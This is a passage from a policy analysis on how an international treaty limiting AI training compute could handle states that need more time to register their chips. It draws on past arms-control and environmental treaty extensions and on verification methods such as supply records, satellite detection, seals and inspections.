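| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What 10^24 FLOP would be worth after 120 days, at today's efficiency | After one year | Time for rivals to catch up |
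|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.6 years |
| 60 times | 3.8 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | 11 months |

Algorithms might improve more slowly under a limit than they have so far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations, a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. It also suggests that both bring larger benefits as training runs grow. If developers could no longer increase the size of their runs, they might gain less from such ideas. The limit would then remain effective for longer, but a state that had exceeded it during a delay would also keep its advantage for longer.

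Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size during an extension could make the limit much too loose before the late state had finished its register.

### Supply records and registers

Before agreeing to a delay, the other parties would want to know how many chips the applicant still had to find. Supply records can provide an estimate because chip production is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If suppliers had shipped 60,000 chips to a country whose unfinished register listed 50,000, inspectors would know that roughly 10,000 were missing.

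Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track new chips from factory to data centre. Records of older chips are less complete. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

A register of who owns chips does not show where the chips are or how the owners use them. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may not appear in any formal record.

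### Satellite images and electricity use

Inspectors can look for missing data centres from above. In one published test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about the demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten combined this result with evidence on cooling equipment and electricity use. The second and third columns below come from the arithmetic above, and the last summarises their findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide:

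| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Multiple of the limit in 120 days | Can satellites and power data find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 410 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 41 | Usually |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 4.1 | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 293 days | 0.4 | Very unlikely |

Remote monitoring therefore cannot reliably detect some sites that are large enough to break the limit within a few weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. Their threshold of 10,000 relies on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

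Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can see a steady demand of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power in much the same way as data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes rogue data centres as very hard to detect and therefore recommends tracking the chips instead.

Power readings are much more useful at a site that inspectors know about. If the meters are reliable and the building draws almost no electricity, nobody is training a large model there. The other parties could therefore check a promise to switch off a declared data centre much more easily than a claim that no undeclared ones existed.

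### Seals, cameras and visits

Physical inspection is the most mature way to check known sites. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. Inspectors could seal a room of servers, record the serial numbers and return to see whether anyone had opened the room. This would show that the chips were still there and, combined with power readings, that they were switched off. Tamper-proof enclosures for servers that are still running are less advanced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists their design and manufacture among the work that remains.

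Inspectors can examine only the places they know about or have reason to suspect. The MIRI draft borrows its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever used them under that convention. Governments might be equally reluctant to accuse a country that had just admitted it was late, so an extension agreement should schedule some visits in advance.

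### What the chips are running

Many late states would want to keep using their chips for inference, which means running finished models to answer questions or carry out tasks. Inspectors would then have to check that the same chips were not training a new model. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways of doing this:

- Security features inside the chips could log what they do. This would give the most detail, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's design and maker, and some existing chips might need replacing.
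- Devices attached to the network could record the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator had declared. Engineers might be able to add these to existing data centres.
- Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared work on computers they trusted and check that the total matched.

Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually work, but they expect that the technical checks could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Work published in 2026 still consisted of proposals and components. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes training logs that would include regular snapshots of the model, so that an inspector could replay a section of the training and check whether it produced the next snapshot. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted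 Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how a state had used its chips, but they would still have to decide whether that use was allowed.

Confirming which model produced an answer may be possible sooner. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as a near-term option when the model runs in a protected area of a chip, and estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. The basic technology is already in commercial use, but the large AI services have not built it into their products, so a government that needed more time next year could not rely on it.

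### Interviews, whistleblowers and research

Inspectors could start interviewing people almost immediately. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its inspectors question staff at the facilities they visit. Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

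Employees can reveal sites that satellites miss and explain why a register is incomplete, but nobody knows how reliably they would do so. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a small site has few staff. An interview in which nobody mentions a secret cluster is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

Algorithmic research is even harder to check. According to Scher, an earlier study of innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to produce about half of those innovations. A cluster of 8 is half the size of the smallest that states would have to register, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers could therefore make useful discoveries during a delay, even in a country that had registered all its large sites.

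Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing when someone used a discovery. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers often need a bigger cluster to test them. Scher proposes that inspectors check the training code used on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. He also suggests placing auditors inside the main AI companies, whose staff are the most likely to make such discoveries.

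Running existing models may also contribute to AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research when an agreement took effect. If so, a state that complied late could gain from running existing models, even if it trained nothing new. Software can screen what people ask a model to do, but inspectors would need to apply it to nearly every relevant cluster to be confident of the result.

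### What a late state could do with its chips in the meantime

An extension should move only the date for registering and consolidating chips. The limits on training and research would still apply, and the state that needs more time would accept temporary restrictions on its chips. The state could then keep its hardware without gaining much from the delay.

The safest option would be to switch off the chips that the state had found but not yet moved to a monitored site. Inspectors would record and seal them, then check the power supply and visit without warning. The MIRI draft already requires a shutdown wherever inspectors cannot otherwise be sure how a state is using its hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat shutdown as the reliable fallback, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

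A government cannot seal chips it has not found, but it could order owners to switch off any covered cluster until they registered it. Most owners are companies or universities, and many would presumably obey, especially if registration took only a few days and the penalty was large. Inspectors could not confirm that everyone had complied, but they could compare the number of clusters registered each week with the supply records to see whether the gap was closing.

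The late state should also stop installing new AI chips until it finishes its register. Suppliers could hold back deliveries, and the other parties could check this through the same records. The stock of chips would then stay the same size during the delay, like a chemical stockpile awaiting destruction.

Some data centres could not close for four months because hospitals or essential public services depended on them. Inspectors could stay at these sites full-time, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a country could hardly receive inspectors at 300 small clusters, so it would have to move those it needed into a few larger buildings and switch off the others.

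At the sites that stayed open, operators could run approved models but not train new ones. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) explains how slower connections between groups of chips could help enforce this. During a large training run, the groups repeatedly exchange updates to the model, but they hardly need to communicate when running a finished one. If inspectors limited these connections, inference could continue while large-scale training became very inefficient.

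The right limit would depend on the size of each group, and better methods for training across slow connections could make any limit less effective. Inference-only operation would therefore give weaker assurance than a shutdown, and the parties should reserve it for sites with resident inspectors. They should also bar these sites from running models that could do a significant amount of AI research. Scher would prefer a list of approved models to a list of banned ones, because testers cannot reliably establish that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

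### Objections about secrecy and cost

Governments may object that foreign inspectors would learn military secrets, copy valuable models or see private data. The MIRI draft reduces these risks by allowing more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. It also bars inspectors reviewing a training run from taking data or storage devices away. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for limiting access. It let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories, but not enter the factories.

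A shutdown also makes it easier to keep secrets. To confirm that a room of chips is off, inspectors need access to its seals and power supply, but not to any code. A government that wants to keep the chips running has to reveal more. The late state could choose shutdown or fuller inspection for each building, and would probably switch off some sites rather than open them to that inspection.

This would not solve the problem of a military data centre that a government refused to close or let inspectors enter. Other states could estimate its size but not confirm what its chips were being used for. Barnett expects some states to refuse access to such sites, though he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. If a late state refused, its partners would have to judge whether the site was small enough to tolerate, and a site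 with 10,000 H100-equivalents clearly would not be.

Monitoring could also harm people who have broken no rules. Scher warns that governments could misuse it for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that careless restrictions could damage harmless work. An extension agreement could limit interviews to staff at unregistered sites and end the extra powers when the state finished its register.

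The cost of idle chips is easier to estimate. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. If the chips remained useful for four years, leaving them idle for 120 days would waste about 8 per cent of that, or $26 million. The owners would also lose income from customers, which could be much more than $26 million, but they would save on electricity.

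That burden is small compared with the benefit of stopping a data centre that could otherwise perform 41 times the permitted computation, and it would give the state a reason to finish early. It would be less fair to a university that had reported its cluster on time and was waiting for an overworked ministry to process the form. The government could compensate such owners or give them access to a monitored data centre while they wait.

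## What makes an extension credible: the cases compared

A late state that agrees to switch off its chips gives its rivals some reason to believe that it only needs time. In the eight cases, other governments asked for very different assurances, and sometimes for none. The rules for moving a date also varied:

| Case | Who may ask | Who decides, and how | Outer limit | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
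| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament by majority, Council by qualified majority | None | Duties start on the old date |
| Chemical weapons | A state that has them | All members, normally by consensus | 15 years from entry into force | Old deadline stands |
| Landmines | A state with mined areas | Majority of members voting, usually without a vote | None, but ten years per extension | Old deadline stands |
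| Ozone treaty | Any party, for everyone's schedule | Two-thirds, with majorities of developing and developed countries; in practice consensus | None | Existing schedule stands |
| CFE flank limits | Any party | All 30 parties | None | Old limits stand |
| New START | Either party | Both parties | Five extra years | Treaty ends |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No request needed; decision due after 25 years | Majority of members; in 1995 without a vote | None | Unclear |
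| Iran | Any participant | 2014–15: all seven governments. 2025: nine Security Council votes and no veto | None | 2014–15: freeze and sanctions relief end. 2025: UN sanctions return |

The terms and results were just as different:

| Case | What others checked meanwhile | What they demanded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing | Nothing from companies | High-risk duties start 12 or 16 months later |
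| Chemical weapons | Destruction, through inspectors at the plants | Plans, and reports every 90 days | India and South Korea met their new dates; Russia and the United States finished years late |
| Landmines | States' own reports | Work plans and progress reports | 40 of 63 affected states got more time; 11 of them have finished |
| Ozone treaty | Reported production and use; gases in the atmosphere | Earlier cuts, with money for developing countries | HCFC dates moved forward; Russia stopped making CFCs five years late, without an extension |
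| CFE flank limits | Extra data and up to ten more inspections a year | Interim ceilings | Russia missed the new date and won a higher limit |
| New START | Data only, as inspections had stopped | Nothing | Five more years, then expiry |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear material in non-nuclear states | Promises of disarmament and regular reviews | Permanent treaty, several promises unmet |
| Iran | 2014–15: enrichment plants, daily. 2025: no access to the enriched uranium | 2014–15: conversion of uranium. 2025: inspections, an account of the uranium, and talks | Six extensions and a deal in 2015; no postponement in 2025 |

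### Inability or choice

Scholars disagree about why states miss treaty deadlines, and so about how their partners should respond. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They traced most apparent violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that large economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, for example, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC use. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. On this view, a late state usually needs clearer rules, assistance and a realistic plan. Sanctions are expensive and hard to organise, and they don't help a government collect data.

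This account fits some duties better than others. Chayes and Chayes noted that any government can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, because it only has to refrain from testing. A government that promises to cut pollution has to change what companies and drivers do, and may fail despite trying. Rich countries have this trouble too. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on American and West German suppliers, although both countries should have been able to control their exports. An AI treaty would contain both kinds of duty. A government might be unable to find every small cluster on its territory, but it could hardly claim that it couldn't stop a training run in a data centre it had already declared.

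Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that a good compliance record may only mean that governments sign easy treaties. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to simpler music. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deep treaties need stronger penalties because states gain more by cheating on them.

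Their model has two countries that would otherwise impose 100 per cent tariffs on each other's goods. They agree to lower them, but each can gain by raising its tariff again until the other retaliates. With the values Downs and colleagues chose, two periods of retaliation were enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation could not protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures mean little outside the example, but the general rule is that the cheat must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gained by cheating. Under an AI limit, that penalty could be very large, because a state might gain a great deal from a model its rivals had agreed not to train.

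The eight cases divide mainly by whether the late state still wanted what it had promised to give up. The United States and Russia had little use left for their nerve agents, and both destroyed them without facing sanctions. Russia's CFC producers closed their plants with money from donors. These cases favour Chayes and Chayes. But Russia wanted to keep its armour in the North Caucasus, and help with planning would not have removed it. Russia reduced it while NATO governments were refusing to ratify a looser limit, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

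Both sides can cite the ozone treaty as evidence. Downs and colleagues thought it shallow, and pointed out that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified it. The 2007 decision on HCFCs demanded much more of developing countries, though funding and cheaper substitutes made it easier to accept. Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But under an AI limit, better algorithms would probably make cooperation harder.

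Inability is also a less reliable excuse than it sounds. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had clear wording and gave governments enough time, yet those with greater political capacity did not comply better. Chayes and Chayes also never argued that partners should tolerate all lateness equally. Treaty members accept some deviation, much as police officers ignore drivers who are slightly above the speed limit, but they accept less where their own security depends on what others do. An AI limit would be one of the cases where they accept little.

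### How much prominent cases can prove

The eight cases are well documented because something went wrong or powerful governments took part. Routine, undisputed extensions are missing, and so are treaties that governments never signed because the deadlines looked impossible. Russia took part in six of the eight, so the cases are hardly independent.

Downs and colleagues had the same difficulty with their examples of cheating, and presented them as counterexamples instead of typical cases. It makes sense to use the eight cases here the same way. One case can refute a rule, such as the idea that an outer limit guarantees completion, but eight are not enough to establish how often extensions succeed or what share of applicants are sincere.

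Larger studies avoid some of this bias, but they address different questions. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) used bilateral investment treaties to test their theory that governments renegotiate when they learn what their commitments involve in practice, for instance through arbitration. This helps explain why treaties change, but it doesn't show whether a state given more time used it honestly.

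### Fixed terms and the price of an escape

States often limit how long they are bound by a treaty. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treated a fixed term as insurance against events that nobody can predict at signing. In a random sample of agreements, she found that fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was greater and governments were more averse to risk, and less common where such terms were more burdensome. Her later book, *The Continent of International Law*, reports that the typical agreement in a random sample has an end date, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. About 70 per cent of the agreements allow withdrawal, but only 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the treaty.

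A fixed term is most useful if governments learn something before it ends. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos modelled states that were unsure how an agreement would divide its benefits. The more unsure they were, the more they wanted a short term followed by renegotiation. But a short term is less useful when outside events make it hard to tell what the agreement has done. Governments would probably have this problem with an AI limit. If five years passed without a catastrophe, some would credit the limit and others would conclude that the danger had never been serious.

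*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that an escape clause must also carry a penalty for using it. The paper studies trade agreements, which governments sign without knowing how strongly their own industries will later demand protection. Under world trade rules, a government may temporarily protect an industry if it compensates the exporters or accepts equivalent retaliation. If this penalty is too light, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too heavy, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. A government that accepts the penalty shows that it means to comply again later. Having an escape clause also makes the agreement easier to conclude.

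The cases fit the first half of this argument quite well. Extensions for mine clearance require little of governments and have become common, and the EU's delay required nothing of companies.

A simple price for an extension would be less useful under an AI treaty than in trade, because a condition can separate honest applicants from dishonest ones only if it burdens the dishonest ones more. In trade, the government that pays is normally the one under the most pressure at home, which is the government the clause is meant to help. Under an AI limit, the government willing to pay the most for another four months might be the one with a valuable training run to finish. Rosendorff and Milner also assumed two identical countries, so their model is of little use for judging a late state that is far more powerful than its partners.

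### Telling a slow state from a stalling one

Suppose that 100 states ask for more time to register their chips. Seventy are sincere, meaning that they are trying to comply and cannot finish. Thirty are stalling because they want to go on using unregistered chips. The other parties cannot tell them apart, so they offer each state an extension on condition that it accepts strict inspection. In this invented example, 90 per cent of the sincere states accept, but only 30 per cent of the stalling ones do:

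| | Accept inspection | Refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere states | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Stalling states | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| All states | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Share that are sincere | 87.5% | 25% | 70% |

Of the 72 states that accept, 63 are sincere, so acceptance raises the chance that a state is sincere from 70 to 87.5 per cent. Only 7 of the 28 that refuse are sincere, so refusal lowers it to 25 per cent. The other parties can make these inferences from a state's answer, before any inspection.

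The answers are informative only because sincere states accept inspection three times as often as stalling ones. If 90 per cent of the stalling states accepted too, 27 of them would join the 63 sincere ones, and an accepting state would still have a 70 per cent chance of being sincere. This will happen whenever stalling states gain more from a delay than they lose from inspection. Suppose a delay is worth 100 points to a stalling state, which can use it to finish a training run, and 50 to a sincere state, which avoids a breach. Either would lose 20 points in secrecy from inspection. If the inspectors only count chips, both states gain more than they lose, so both accept.

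Adding a fee of 60 points would make things worse. The slow state would refuse, because it would lose 80 points to gain 50, while the stalling state would still come out 20 points ahead. Requiring both states to switch off their unregistered chips instead would work much better. The delay might then be worth only 10 points to the stalling state, so it would refuse. The slow state would lose some income from idle chips, perhaps another 10 points, but would still gain 20.

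The flank agreement failed in roughly this way. Inspectors could record Russia's armour but not remove it, so Russia's acceptance of inspections was little evidence that it meant to comply. Iran had much less to gain from delay in 2014, because its programme was frozen.

A sincere government may also refuse inspection because it has military secrets at its data centres or expects an attack, as Iran did in 2025. If only half of the sincere states accepted inspection, 35 of the 56 states that refused (62.5 per cent) would be sincere. Letting a state choose a shutdown instead of fuller inspection would reduce this problem.

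The starting estimate also matters. If other governments thought that only 20 of the 100 applicants were sincere, acceptance would raise the chance that an applicant was sincere to only 43 per cent. They might well start with an estimate that low for a rival that had missed earlier deadlines.

Intermediate deadlines provide more evidence of whether a state is sincere. Suppose the 72 states that accepted must register half of their missing chips within 30 days, and 80 per cent of the sincere states but only 20 per cent of the stalling ones do so. A state that met this deadline would have about a 97 per cent probability of being sincere. A state that missed it would still have a 64 per cent probability of being slow rather than stalling. A single missed step is therefore a reason to ask questions and shorten the extension, but weak proof of bad faith.

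Even a high probability that a state is not stalling may not be enough. Among the states that accept inspection, one in eight is stalling. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty could easily tolerate that rate, but under an AI limit a single stalling state with a large hidden data centre might be too many.

### Outer limits and renewable extensions

The chemical weapons treaty limited extensions to a final date that the United States did not expect to meet, while the landmine treaty's renewable extensions let Britain put off clearing the Falklands. Neither rule made a badly delayed state finish quickly, but states that missed the chemical weapons treaty's final date were in breach.

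Koplow wants future treaties to press states to eliminate banned weapons as soon as practicable, but not to "demand the impossible" or put the whole treaty at risk when a delay is unavoidable. The Chemical Weapons Convention did neither very well, and its members had to improvise rules for states that missed even the latest deadline it allowed.

An AI treaty could settle this in advance. A state might receive 60 extra days if it presented a credible plan, then two further periods of 30 days if it had met its intermediate deadlines. After those 120 days, it would have to hand over to a monitored facility any chips it had found but not registered. The state would know the consequence of missing the outer limit, and its partners would not have to choose between granting another extension and declaring a breach.

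Limiting how late a state can comply protects the states that do comply, but limiting how long the treaty itself can be renewed, as New START did, helps any state that wants to be free of it.

### Peers, experts and great powers

Governments that judge each other's extension requests tend to be generous, as members of the Mine Ban Treaty have been, partly because they may later need extensions themselves. An AI treaty would probably also face the opposite problem, because a rival on the deciding body could refuse an honest request just to embarrass the applicant.

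Experts were stricter when they had criteria to apply. Under the ozone treaty, the methyl bromide exemptions they reviewed almost disappeared, while quarantine uses, which governments never had to justify, continued. But governments rarely let experts make the final decision. The EU's legislators refused to let even the Commission decide when the high-risk rules would start.

Great powers can act quickly, but their decisions depend on their wider relations. New START's extension depended on an American election, and in 2025 the Security Council split over Iran largely along existing divisions.

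The cases conflict less if one separates establishing the facts from making the decision. International inspectors confirmed how much uranium Iran had diluted and how many tons of nerve agent Russia had destroyed, and governments then decided how to respond. An AI treaty could require its technical body to report within a fixed time on whether an applicant's plan met published criteria. For small clusters, that report could settle the matter unless the parties voted to overturn it. The United States and China would almost certainly insist on making decisions about large data centres themselves.

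The criteria would need careful drafting. Chayes and Chayes warned that broad wording leaves room for honest disagreement, and that detailed wording creates loopholes and can make a treaty so complex that only a few experts understand it. A test such as "has registered 80 per cent of the chips shown in supply records" is easy to apply, but a government could pass it while hiding one large site. A second test, based on the largest unexplained electricity user, would make that harder.

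### What happens if nobody agrees

Negotiators can choose the default outcome, and with it which government has to persuade the others. Each choice has a typical danger:

| Default outcome | Who must persuade the others | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old deadline stands | The late state | Chemical weapons | An honest state falls into breach |
| Treaty ends | States that want to keep the limit | New START | The limit disappears in a deadlock |
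| Penalty takes effect | The accused state | Iran in 2025 | A weak accusation succeeds |
| Extension begins | States that distrust the applicant | None of the eight | A rival gains time by obstructing the decision |

A government that prefers what will happen without an extension can wait. Iran was in that position until August 2025, when Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. After that, waiting favored the three European governments.

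Trade negotiators reversed a default in a similar way. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members adopted rulings only by consensus, so the losing government could block them. When governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they agreed to adopt every ruling, and to authorise retaliation, unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues saw this as evidence that governments wanted stronger enforcement once they had made deeper commitments. But the new rule relied on a working appeal body. By December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments that the body could no longer hear cases, so a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing. Snapback had a comparable weakness. The sanctions returned automatically, but Russia and China did not accept them as valid.

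An AI treaty can set different defaults for different obligations. The limit on training should stay in force if the parties disagree, because a lapse could let every state start a larger run at once. The default for registering small clusters could be softer. If the council had not answered an extension request within 20 days, the applicant would receive 30 more days on condition that its unregistered chips stayed off. This would protect an honest state from a slow or divided council, while a state that was stalling would gain little.

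The default during an extension could be stricter. If the state missed an intermediate deadline, the extension would end unless the parties voted to continue it. Suppliers could also withhold new chips until inspectors confirmed the register, as the six powers did with some of Iran's money. Such a default is harder to ignore than a resolution, because the parties or inspectors have to act before the late state receives more time or chips.

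### When the late state is powerful

Great powers have missed treaty deadlines without losing rights, while weaker states have lost rights under the same treaties. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's vote but not Russia's or the United States'. The ozone treaty's parties helped Russia but suspended North Korea's HCFC trade. The offences and circumstances differed, but power evidently mattered too. Chayes and Chayes recall that American pressure in the 1970s ended South Korean and Taiwanese plans for reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium for bombs. Nobody has put comparable pressure on the nuclear powers to keep their own promise to disarm.

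A good argument for leniency is that a treaty on chemical weapons or AI is worth little if the largest possessors leave. But leniency can also encourage the next violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the Soviet Union and the United States to place certain radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought the lack of a reaction contributed to the later Soviet decision to build one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. They could not prove it, but the flank agreement followed a similar course, with one concession in 1996 and another in 1999.

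A government's expectations about its own strength also affect the terms it will accept. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow more powerful gives up more by joining a treaty that is hard to leave. If China expected to overtake the United States in AI, it would probably want a short treaty with an easy exit, and the United States would have reason to want a long one that is hard to leave. Each would judge the other's request for more time with those interests in mind.

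Penalties for a powerful state must work without its consent. The state could probably block a decision to suspend its vote, and losing the vote would hurt it far less than a forbidden model could benefit it. Withholding chips would hurt more, but the United States and its partners control most of the supply, so the threat would be much stronger against China than against the United States. China would want some equivalent protection before it agreed.

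Reputation may not be enough to make an extension credible. Finke notes that its value depends partly on whether states with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which is uncertain. A government that believed it was close to a decisive lead might care little about its reputation for keeping deadlines.

The other parties should therefore insist that a powerful state meet the conditions before its extension begins. Inspectors would first seal the chips, and the parties would then move the date. NATO governments followed the same order with Russia's flank limits after 1999.
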